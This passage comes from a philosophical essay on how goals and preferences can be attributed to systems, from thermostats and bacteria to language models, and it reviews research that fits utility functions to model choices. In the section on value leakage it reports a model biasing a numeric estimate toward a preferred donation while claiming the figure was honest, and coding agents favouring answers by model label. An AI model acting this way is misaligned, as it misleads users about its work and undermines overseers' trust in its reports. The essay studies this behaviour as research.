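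Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain what happens by combining laws of nature with starting conditions, and we could also invent a "law" that produces the actual history of the universe from any starting conditions. Few people conclude from this that simplicity can't help physicists find the laws. This is a good reply to the indifferent planner, because if human behaviour comes from goals and methods of planning, the shortest description of that behaviour may well have to include them. It is less effective against the anti-rational twin, whose description includes the same goals with the signs reversed.

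A more modest reply is that we can assume some things about people instead of learning everything from their behaviour. The assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random rules out the anti-rational planner, and the assumption that they would have acted differently if they had wanted something else rules out the indifferent planner. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, will be sufficient when combined with enough data. They think people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

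The observer supplies these assumptions, but that doesn't mean the observer supplies the goal. A detective may need to assume that witnesses usually tell the truth, but that assumption doesn't determine who committed the murder. For the thermostat, though, the second assumption is hard to interpret. Turning its dial to 18 changes its behaviour by changing its rule, and we still have no evidence of a wish that the rule serves. The three readings of the thermostat seem to be different descriptions of the same switch. With a program that stores a score for each move and plays the highest-scoring one, we can change the scores, and if its choices change too, they depend on the scores. But someone could still call the scores penalties and say that the program seeks the largest penalty.

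### Agency relative to a frame

If an observer always has to add something, perhaps no system is an agent in itself. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices made in advance. They adapt a definition from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They then argue that each of these four conditions depends on a choice.

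First, someone has to decide where the system's boundary is. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which we might count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. With a thermostat, we could include only the switch, or the boiler as well.

Second, we must be able to tell whether an action starts inside the boundary. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of the movement, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. But testing this formally requires a causal model, and whether a model of a given situation contains an agent can depend on which variables we choose.

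The third premise is that any system can be described as having a goal. If the reward is always 0, every policy is optimal, so this reward function fits every system. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be described as having that goal, and a rock could be described as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as Dennett's rule that a goal should be useful for prediction.

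The fourth premise is about adaptation. A thermostat that switches on when the room gets cold has changed its output in response to its input. But it has followed the same rule all along, so someone who counts only changes of rule as adaptation will say it hasn't adapted.

Agency requires all four conditions, and each depends on a choice, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency also depends on a choice. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a precise definition of a frame for later work.

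The step I would expect most readers to question is that the choices are arbitrary.

Someone has to choose a boundary, but a boundary around half the thermostat and half the cat beside it would be useless for predicting either. The premises are also weaker than the conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim only that the answer about the source of action depends on the variables in some cases, and they claim the same about adaptation for many systems. Perhaps every sensible frame counts a flapping bird as an agent. They could reply that we would still need some frame to reach that verdict. That is true, but the choice among sensible frames would then not affect whether the bird counts as an agent.

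### Relative and real

Agency may be real even if it is relative to a frame. A passenger on a train is motionless relative to her seat and moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both speeds are real. Physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame, but nobody has yet found such a rule for agency.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers another way to combine the two ideas. Its example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, or 900 answers to yes-or-no questions. Describing the blocks takes far fewer. If a bad printer gets 1 percent of the dots wrong, you can describe the blocks and then list the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to locate each exception, so the list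 takes only 90. But if half the dots are wrong, the list takes 4,500 bits, and sending the picture dot by dot is shorter.

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, also explains Dennett's patterns in terms of how far we can compress the data. By this standard, a goal is real if mentioning it lets us leave a lot of detail out of our description of the system. A player who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can predict good moves in positions nobody has seen, without a list of positions and replies.

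We can rank the readings that McGregor and colleagues leave unranked by how much each one shortens the description of the system's behavior. To describe the environment in which one wrong click ruins everything, we have to write out the thermostat's whole policy, so the supposed goal doesn't shorten the description. The wish for a warm room barely shortens it, because "heat below 20 degrees, otherwise stop" is already very short. But we can't use compression to distinguish a goal from its opposite, since the anti-rational reading of the chess computer is only two minus signs longer.

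The more general difficulty McAllister raises is that data contain many patterns, and we need to know which ones count. Dennett accepts that two observers can find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that both patterns may be real. One friend might think a man is mean and sometimes generous to impress people, while another thinks he is generous and sometimes short of money. If both predict him equally well, Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one of them right. But such ties should be rare, because the friends will usually disagree about what he would do if he secretly won the lottery.

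### Measuring goal-directedness

A system can also fit a goal more or less well. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) follow Dennett's idea that we should attribute a goal when doing so helps us predict behaviour. Their measure of how much it helps is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Suppose we want to know how far a system pursues a utility function U. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, we find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does by U. We then choose whichever of these policies, q, best predicts the system's real policy, π, and compare its predictions with blind guessing:

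MEG = maximum over q of E[sum over decisions of (log q(action, given what the system observes) − log(1/n))]

Here n is the number of possible actions, and E is the average when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural ones.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and runs towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction is also that it will run towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of that prediction is

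0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing gives log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse has a MEG of −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one decision between two actions, and a mouse that runs at random has a MEG of 0. Multiplying all the utilities by 2 doesn't change the MEG. A system always has a MEG of 0 for a utility function that its actions can't affect.

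A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score as a measure of how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and this mouse clearly isn't avoiding the cheese by accident. They note that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. Adding the sign relies on the assumption that people usually succeed, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed we can't get from behaviour.

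If we don't know a system's goal, we can test a class of utility functions and take the one that best predicts the system's behavior. For instance, we might suspect that an app is trying to change its users' tastes without knowing in which direction. But the class must not be too large. If it includes a reward for every possible response to every possible input, any deterministic system gets the highest score, for the same reason that McGregor and colleagues could find an environment for any deterministic policy.

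The score also depends on which situations we include. Suppose a rock always rolls left down a slope, and we call its direction a decision and reaching the bottom its goal. If the left path is always clear and the right always blocked, the rock scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. Now suppose the left path is blocked half the time and the right path the other half. The rock still rolls left every time, so it reaches the bottom only half the time, as it would by chance, and its score drops to 0. A mouse that looks for the open path still scores 0.69.

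William James made a similar comparison in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). When nothing is in the way, iron filings move towards a magnet as directly as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings just press against the card, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds a way over it. An observer has to decide to consider what happens when there is a wall, but whether Romeo would climb it is a fact about Romeo.

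### Plus and quus

Facts about what a system would do may still leave out what would count as a mistake. Saul Kripke made this argument about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

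x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. All your earlier answers fit both addition and quus, and so does any instruction you gave yourself, since you might have meant its words in an unusual way too. Kripke asks which fact about you rules out quus, even though it seems absurd that you meant it.

Saying that plus is simpler doesn't answer the sceptic, who doubts that there is a fact for simplicity to help us find. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is easier in this respect, because they assume that the person has a true reward function and ask only whether an observer can discover it.

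Dispositionalists answer that you were disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked, and that such dispositions settle what you meant. Kripke objects that plus applies to numbers so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. He also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions settled meaning, someone who regularly forgets to carry the one would mean a strange function for which all her answers are right. His main objection is that what you meant should determine what you ought to say, whereas a disposition determines what you will say.

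The same problem arises for goals. Suppose the spring in a thermostat weakens over ten years, and the thermostat now switches on at 18 degrees instead of 20. Its owner calls this a fault, but the spring was disposed to weaken from the start, so we could equally say that the thermostat is correctly following the rule "20 degrees at first, and 18 later". Kripke let the designer's intentions settle which rule a machine follows, but he did not think the same answer could work for people.

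Dispositionalists reply that we should look at what someone would do under good conditions, with enough time, memory and attention. Scientists often idealize in this way, for example when they describe how a ball would roll without friction. Kripke answers that nobody knows what you would say if your brain were large enough to add such enormous numbers, and that you might go mad. And if we define good conditions as those in which you would give the correct sum, we have already assumed that you meant plus.

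Simon Blackburn's better reply, from 1984, is that people are also disposed to check and correct their answers. The woman who forgets to carry the one may count out the coins, see that her total is wrong and take it back. Her dispositions as a whole then fit plus much better than they fit the strange function, and she herself applies the standard she failed to meet. The old thermostat has no such disposition. An engineer could add a second sensor that adjusts the first, but if the second also drifts, we have to ask again which reading is wrong.

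Some philosophers reject Kripke's demand for an "ought". They say that if you mean plus, 125 is correct, and whether you ought to say it depends on other things, such as whether you want to give the right answer. On this view, a dispositionalist only has to explain which answers are correct, which is easier but still requires a way to choose which dispositions count. Suppose the woman who promised to help her brother stays in bed on Saturday, then feels ashamed and calls him at noon to apologize. She was disposed to do both. A dispositionalist will say that the apology shows what she was committed to, and Kripke would ask why the apology shows this better than staying in bed does.

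## Whether utilities fitted to language models guide what they do

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. A company then trains it to act as an assistant by rewarding helpful answers, but nobody specifies how much it should value a pet parrot compared with a cure for malaria. If its answers to such questions still fit a utility function, that function is not an assigned objective, unlike a warehouse robot's points. But the function may only summarize the answers. A historian who has studied Napoleon could say which of two outcomes he would have preferred, and a utility function might fit her answers very well even though she doesn't want any of those outcomes herself.

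### Fitting a utility function to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to say which outcome it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the results. A model that always answered "A" would come out as indifferent. So would a model that had no ranking of the two outcomes, because it had no way to say so.

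Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so the researchers used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose x in 84 percent of trials. If the two means were equal, it should choose x half the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

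Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and had fewer circular preferences. If a model chose between each pair of outcomes at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but for the largest models less than 1 percent did. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense" and become more coherent as models grow.

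The low rate of cycles is a real finding, since the answers could have been too inconsistent for any utility function to fit. But the historian's answers about Napoleon would also contain few cycles. Larger models know more about which outcomes people consider desirable, so they may only have become better at a task like hers.

### Better and worse versions of an outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test of coherence. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers A+ (a better version of A) to A, then choosing B over A+ would complete a cycle.

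They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven with the original in the middle. A ladder about a town's buses, for example, might run from a bus that hardly ever comes to one every five minutes. Human reviewers and another language model checked the 146 ladders, and 100 passed. The models under test then chose between each rung and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair.

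A model passes on a ladder and a comparison outcome if it never chooses a higher rung less often than a lower one. If it chooses the seven rungs in 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 percent of trials, it fails because of the small dip at the fifth rung. These are the percentages of such tests that six models passed, with and without the chance to reason in writing before they answered:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
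|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Reasoning greatly improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered those of GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Size did not predict the scores. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60 percent of its tests without reasoning.

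Badly written ladders probably don't explain the failures, because the models chose the better of two rungs about 97 percent of the time when they compared them directly. A model could tell that a bus every five minutes is better than a bus every hour, but it might still choose some other outcome over the five-minute bus and not over the hourly one.

However, a model can also pass easily by ignoring the rungs. If it always chooses to save a life rather than improve the buses, it picks the buses in 0 percent of trials on every rung, so its curve never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was almost flat, and it showed a statistically clear upward trend less often than any other model. Flat curves can still be coherent, as they would be for the man who never trades loyalty for money. By contrast, a version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training passed only 10.1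 percent of its tests, although 87.4 percent of its curves had a clear upward trend. The researchers calculated its preferences from the probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a tiny dip would have counted as a failure.

The result counts against the idea that a single precise ranking underlies all the answers, but it does not refute Mazeika and colleagues' finding about cycles. Three outcomes picked at random are usually very different, while neighbouring rungs are nearly the same. A model could rank the random outcomes reliably and still make mistakes about the rungs.

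Models are also inconsistent about amounts of money. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of someone's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model estimates that the person would pay $300 for one room and $400 for another, and both cost the same, the price of the second could rise by $100 before the person stopped preferring it. When the researchers asked directly how far the price could rise, the answers often differed from the amount calculated this way. Even the best-fitting set of values had a typical error of 19 to 45 percent of the price for hotels, though only 2 to 6 percent for flights and apartments. These were judgements about a user's preferences, so they are little evidence of what the models themselves prefer.

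### Offering a model what it prefers

A model's ranking of outcomes might be perfectly coherent and still affect only its answers to questions about that ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by offering outcomes the models preferred as rewards for good work.

Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. Three were about saving lives, one each for people of different religions, people from different countries, and animals of different species, and the fourth was about political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a Thurstonian utility function to each model's choices in each domain. The 28 functions predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4 percent, and none fell below 88.9 percent.

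The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. In each pair of prompts, one offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, ranked saving 60 giraffes near the top of the animal outcomes and saving one jellyfish at the bottom. Three other language models, which were not shown what the prompts had offered, judged which piece of writing was better or declared a tie.

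Excluding ties, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), as we would expect if the offers made no difference. The win rate did not rise when the gap in utility between the two outcomes was bigger, or when the models were allowed to reason before writing their essays.

The models could do better work when the prompt was changed in other ways. When the researchers offered the same good cause in both prompts but added a plea for maximum effort to one, the work written after the plea won 76.8 percent of the comparisons (interval 71.8 to 81.8). Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, instead of "skilled", produced the better work 61.2 percent of the time. The plea lengthened incident reports by about 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than 2.

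This is strong evidence that a ranking can predict a model's choices very well without giving it an incentive to write better. Preferences might affect tasks other than writing, but Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable advantage in smaller checks on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions either. They didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost. The interval is also consistent with a small effect, and the judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons.

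The reason the offers failed is less clear. The models may not have believed that any sponsor would save any giraffes. But in another comparison, offering to fund something harmful made the work worse. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, that work won only 40.5 percent of the time against work from a prompt that offered nothing. We might not expect this if the models had treated every promised consequence as fiction. However, their training may have made them cautious around harmful words, whether or not they believe the harm will happen.

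Or perhaps the models care about doing the task as the user asked, whoever benefits, just as a good surgeon takes equal care with patients she likes and those she doesn't. This fits the effect of the plea for effort, which is part of the request, whereas an offer to save giraffes doesn't change what the user wants from an essay. If this explanation is right, one set of preferences has no effect on the work because another takes priority.

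### Preferences that do affect behaviour

A month later, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) published evidence in *Value Leakage* that models' values do affect their work, even when users don't want them to. The researchers asked models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side was good. In one case, the donation would go to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48 and 41 million before settling on 36 million.

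The models in this experiment had as little reason to believe in the donation as the models that wrote essays. One difference may be that a number below 40 million secures the good donation by itself, so picking the number is almost the same as picking the outcome, while a better essay only improves the model's chances against unknown rivals. The preferences that Zhou and Ackerman measured might affect choices that secure an outcome directly but not those that only make it more likely.

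Betley and colleagues inferred the models' concern for good causes partly from the biased estimates, so that concern isn't independent evidence of what caused the bias. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They asked models which leisure activities they preferred and, in separate conversations, asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, even when they could read a clock and use the time to choose at random.

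In an exploratory experiment, the same researchers found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this sort of effect and didn't find it. The results may differ because of the models, the preferences or the task, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same models. According to Zhou and Ackerman, an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

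A utility function may also work better if researchers fit it to the kind of behaviour they want to predict. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared three models' play in three games about shared resources with their answers to 15 tests of preference, ten of them established and five new. In their utility function, the part about money is

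(1 − a) × own payoff + a × other player's payoff

The estimate of a from the tests was near 0.5 for all three models, as if they cared equally about both players, but the estimate from their play was close to 0 in every game. Suppose a player can keep a token worth 1, or contribute it to a common fund that returns 0.6 to her and 0.8 to the other player. If a is 0.5, contributing is worth 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and keeping is worth 0.5, so she contributes. If a is 0, contributing is worth 0.6 and keeping is worth 1, so she keeps the token.

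Functions that Abels and colleagues fitted to one game helped predict play in the others, so the models behaved consistently across games, but not in the way their test answers suggested. Perhaps the models want what they pursue in the games and answer the tests to make a certain impression. But they may have recognized a game and played to win, as a generous parent might at Monopoly.

Changing a preference would help show whether it causes behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues altered one model's utilities to match the values of a citizen assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias and that the effect carried over to new scenarios. But this kind of change may alter a model's answers about politics without altering anything we would call a preference. Runjin Chen and colleagues intervened more directly in "Persona Vectors" (2025). They found patterns of activity inside language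 models that correspond to traits such as flattering the user, and when they strengthened a pattern, the model showed more of the trait. However, these are broad traits, not rankings of outcomes. A comparable test of a fitted utility would be to find where the model represents its preference for giraffes over jellyfish, reverse that preference, and see whether anything changes besides its answers to that question.

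### Coherence, influence and endorsement

These experiments measure different properties. A system's preferences are coherent if one ranking fits its choices, including choices that researchers didn't use to find the ranking. A preference has influence if the system would act differently without it. A system endorses a preference if it accepts the preference as a good guide to action and would correct itself for departing from it.

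People's preferences can be regular, influence what they do, or have their endorsement, and each of these can occur without the others. Suppose a doctor gives weaker painkillers to patients with foreign accents. The pattern may be regular and affects what she does every day, but she would be horrified to see it in her records. Her brother sincerely believes he should visit their mother more often, but never goes. He endorses a preference that has little or no influence on him.

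Held-out choices and ladders test coherence. To test influence, researchers have to change what is at stake, as Zhou and Ackerman did with their offers, or change the preference itself. Neither method tests endorsement. To test the doctor's endorsement, we could show her the records, ask whether she stands by them, and check her prescriptions a month later.

The same test is harder to run on a language model. We can show a model that its answers rank people of one nationality above another, and ask whether it agrees with that ranking. It may answer no, but that is only another answer, and it might influence the model's choices no more than the ranking does. We can look for a change in its later choices, but most models retain nothing from a conversation once it ends, so the correction may last only minutes, whereas the doctor's would last for years.

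Betley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly claimed to be giving an honest figure while its preference for the good cause was biasing its estimate. Qwen models with a similar bias often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good donation. In another experiment, coding agents gave higher marks to answers labelled with the name of a more capable model, although one model had written all the answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, set this bias aside when told to mark fairly, but OpenAI's Codex did not.

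Coherence and influence are also not enough to make a goal the system's own. Abels and colleagues gave their models written descriptions of what to care about, and the models' play largely followed them. The average estimate of a was 0.05 when the description gave all the weight on money to the player's own payoff, and 0.93 when it gave all that weight to the other player's. These preferences were fairly coherent and clearly affected the play, but they came from a few sentences the researchers had written.

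## Goals that come from self-maintenance

Abels and colleagues specified what their language models should prioritise. A bacterium has no such instructions, but it swims towards food and would soon fall apart without it. Some biologists and philosophers think this is enough for it to have a goal. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps feeding and repairing itself, so food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer may want.

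Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned this idea into mathematics. They object to theories that assign a system a utility function and count information as meaningful if it helps increase that utility. On such a theory, tomorrow's share prices are meaningful to a trader because she wants money. But if a scientist supplies the goal, they argue, the information is meaningful to the scientist and not to the system. They want a goal that comes from the system's own physics, and they think self-maintenance is one.

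### What information is worth to a system

Kolchinsky and Wolpert divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a length of time. They also need a viability function, which measures how far the system still exists when that time is up. Theirs is negative entropy. Entropy, S, measures how widely probability is spread over the states a system might be in:

S = −(sum over states of p log₂ p)

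viability = −S

Here p is the probability of each state. If the system is certain to be in one state, its entropy is 0. A living body can be in far fewer states than its remains can, so a system that has probably fallen apart has high entropy. By one estimate, the ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the ways that make a living one by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million.

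The next step is to scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, so that the system's state no longer carries any information about its surroundings. Both then run on as usual. The value of the information is the viability lost:

value = viability without scrambling − viability with scrambling

If we swap rocks between different fields, they will be just as solid a year later, so any information they carry about their fields has almost no value. A hurricane is less stable, because it needs a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cold air, but if we move it to another stretch of warm sea, it will still be blowing an hour later. If we move a bird that has hidden food for the winter to a random part of the forest, its memory of the hiding places no longer helps it find food and it is more likely to die within the year, so that memory has a high value.

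Suppose a bacterium stores two bits of information. One records whether food is to the left or the right, and the other records which way the water was flowing yesterday, which no longer matters. With this information it always finds the food and ends in a single living state, so its entropy is 0. If we scramble both bits, it finds the food half the time. Otherwise it starves and ends in one of eight equally likely dead states, each with a probability of 1/16. Its entropy is then

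½ × log₂ 2 + 8 × 1/16 × log₂ 16 = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 bits

The information raises the bacterium's viability by 2.5 bits. We can find out which part matters by scrambling one bit at a time. Scrambling the record of yesterday's current doesn't change viability, but scrambling the record of the food lowers it by the full 2.5 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the amount of semantic, or meaningful, information as the smallest amount that preserves the system's full viability. Here that is one bit out of two, so half of what the bacterium stores is meaningful.

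They give a similar model of their own, in which an agent stands in the middle of five places in a row and knows which one contains food. Knowing this takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat food at its own place or either neighboring one, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places, and only 1.37 bits are meaningful. The information is worth about 22.1 bits of viability, or 9.5 for each of the 2.32 bits stored.

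Information can also have a negative value. A mutant bacterium that swam away from the food it detected would always starve, so it would end in one of the eight dead states and have an entropy of 3 bits. If we scrambled its information, it would sometimes find food by accident and its entropy would fall to 2.5 bits. The information is therefore worth −0.5 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use such cases to show how a system can misrepresent the world. It would be more accurate to say that the mutant misuses its information, since it detects the food's location correctly. The mutant does badly by the standard of its own survival, which no designer set.

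However, negative entropy is an unreliable measure of being alive. If every bacterium that starves ends in the same dead state, the mutant is certain to end in that state and has an entropy of 0. Scrambling gives it an even chance of living, which raises its entropy to 1 bit. By the formula, the information that kills it is therefore worth 1 bit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being in one of its living states. They also note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure doesn't require a system to remain the same kind of thing. The probability that the system is in a living state would give the right answer for the mutant, but using it requires someone to specify the living states, which nobody can do even for *E. coli*.

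Later researchers have tried the method on more detailed models. In "Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents" (2023), Damian Sowinski and colleagues simulated a foraging agent and scrambled its information by adding noise to its sensor. Up to a certain level of noise, the agent lived about as long as before, so the sensor had evidently been supplying more information than the agent needed. Beyond that level, its expected lifetime dropped sharply. They measured viability by expected lifetime instead of entropy, which avoids the problem of the mutant, but they also wrote the rule that determines when an agent dies. In the same year, Bianca Ruzzante and colleagues applied the theory to a mathematical model of synthetic cells.

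### What the scientist still chooses

Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the viability function comes from the scientist, just as a utility function might. They argue that the two still differ because the viability function applies to every physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, and because almost any system with a goal must continue to exist to achieve it. But being a means to many goals doesn't make survival a goal itself. A delivery robot needs a charged battery, but its owner charges it so that it can deliver parcels.

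The scientist also chooses the time scale and the boundary of the system. Over an hour, the bird's memory of its hiding places makes no difference to whether it lives. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, so information about the bear has negative value if the system is the bee, but positive value if it is the whole hive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, time scale and starting conditions that maximize the measures of meaningful information, which would identify agents from the physics alone. They leave open which measure to use, and different measures might identify different agents.

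Their definition therefore makes goals relative to a frame, as Abel and colleagues argued agency is. The scientist chooses which bird and which winter to study, but does not decide whether that bird starves that winter.

### A standard from the past

Other theories derive a built-in standard from evolution. According to teleosemantics, what a trait is for, and what it is about, depends on why natural selection favoured it. A frog snaps at small dark spots because its ancestors caught flies that way and survived. A frog that swallows a lead pellet flicked past it has made a mistake, because catching pellets didn't help its ancestors survive.

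This theory can explain goals that self-maintenance can't. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to breed and then dies, though it would live longer if it stayed in the sea. But salmon that swam upstream left descendants, so swimming upstream is the goal of its behaviour.

A theorist has to decide how to describe the frog's evolutionary history, even though nobody chose that history. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies, and flies were food. The philosopher Ruth Millikan says that the frog's signal is about food, because only food explains why snapping helped frogs. Karen Neander says it is about small dark moving things, because the frog's eyes respond to those. On Neander's view, a frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly, but the pellet happened not to be food.

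A stranger problem for teleosemantics comes from a thought experiment Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, rearranges its molecules into an exact copy of Davidson. The copy, Swampman, walks home and seems to recognize Davidson's friends. But he has no evolutionary history, so according to teleosemantics his heart isn't for pumping blood and he has no thoughts about anyone. Most people find this hard to believe, since he would behave exactly like Davidson.

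Millikan accepts the conclusion. She replies that her theory is about real creatures, and that an imaginary one doesn't refute it, just as an imaginary liquid that looks like water doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O. Her reply is reasonable if the theory is meant to explain how real animals came to have purposes. But it doesn't help with organisms that people design from scratch, which might soon exist. For this reason Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject teleosemantics for their own work. If lightning made a bacterium, their measure would give its information the same value as any other bacterium's.

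### Keeping close to a set point

A theory in neuroscience derives rewards from the state of the body. In "Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability" (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin assume that each bodily quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point. Let hᵢ be the level of quantity i and hᵢ* its set point. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points:

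D = (sum over i of |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how much large gaps matter compared with small ones. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The simplest case has one quantity, with n and m both equal to 1. Suppose an animal's blood sugar has a set point of 5 and has fallen to 3. A snack raises it by 1.5, so the drive falls from 2 to 0.5 and the reward is 1.5. A second snack raises it to 6, so the drive rises from 0.5 to 1 and the reward is −0.5. The same food is therefore rewarding when the animal is hungry and unpleasant when it is full, without a separate rule for each case. The animal also can't gain by starving itself for the pleasure of eating later, just as the marathon runner who loses points for slower times can't gain by slowing down.

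But the formula works with any set point. If we replace blood sugar with room temperature and set h* to 20, the formula describes what a thermostat's owner wants. Hamidi and Deacon pointed out that, for animals, such a theory has to rely on evolution to explain the set point.

Set points also change, sometimes for the worse. During an infection the body raises the set point for its temperature, so a woman with a fever may shiver and pull up the blankets at 38 degrees. The fever often helps her recover. Some neuroscientists think that repeated drug use also shifts set points, so that an addict needs the drug to feel normal. Each dose then reduces his drive while damaging his health. We can say that his set point is wrong, but we can't derive that judgment from the formula.

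### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes goals in terms of probability. As Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, summarizes it, an organism must stay within a narrow range of acceptable states, and leaving that range causes surprise. The surprise of an observation o is

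surprise = −log₂ p(o)

where p(o) is the probability that the organism's model gives to it. The organism can reduce surprise by changing its model to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit its model.

Suppose a lizard's model gives a probability of 0.8 to being warm and 0.2 to being cold. Being warm then has a surprise of 0.32 bits and being cold 2.32 bits, so the lizard prefers being warm by 2 bits and crawls into the sun. These probabilities represent what the lizard "expects" in the sense of what it seeks. It needs a separate set for forecasting, because at dusk in October it should predict that it is about to get cold.

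A well-known objection is that an agent that wanted only to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and others have answered that animals like us don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so they would be surprised to stay in one. This answer works only because the preferred probabilities now contain everything the animal wants.

We can in fact write almost any goal in this form. If a finite number of outcomes have utilities U, we can define

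p(o) = 2^U(o) / (sum of 2^U over all outcomes)

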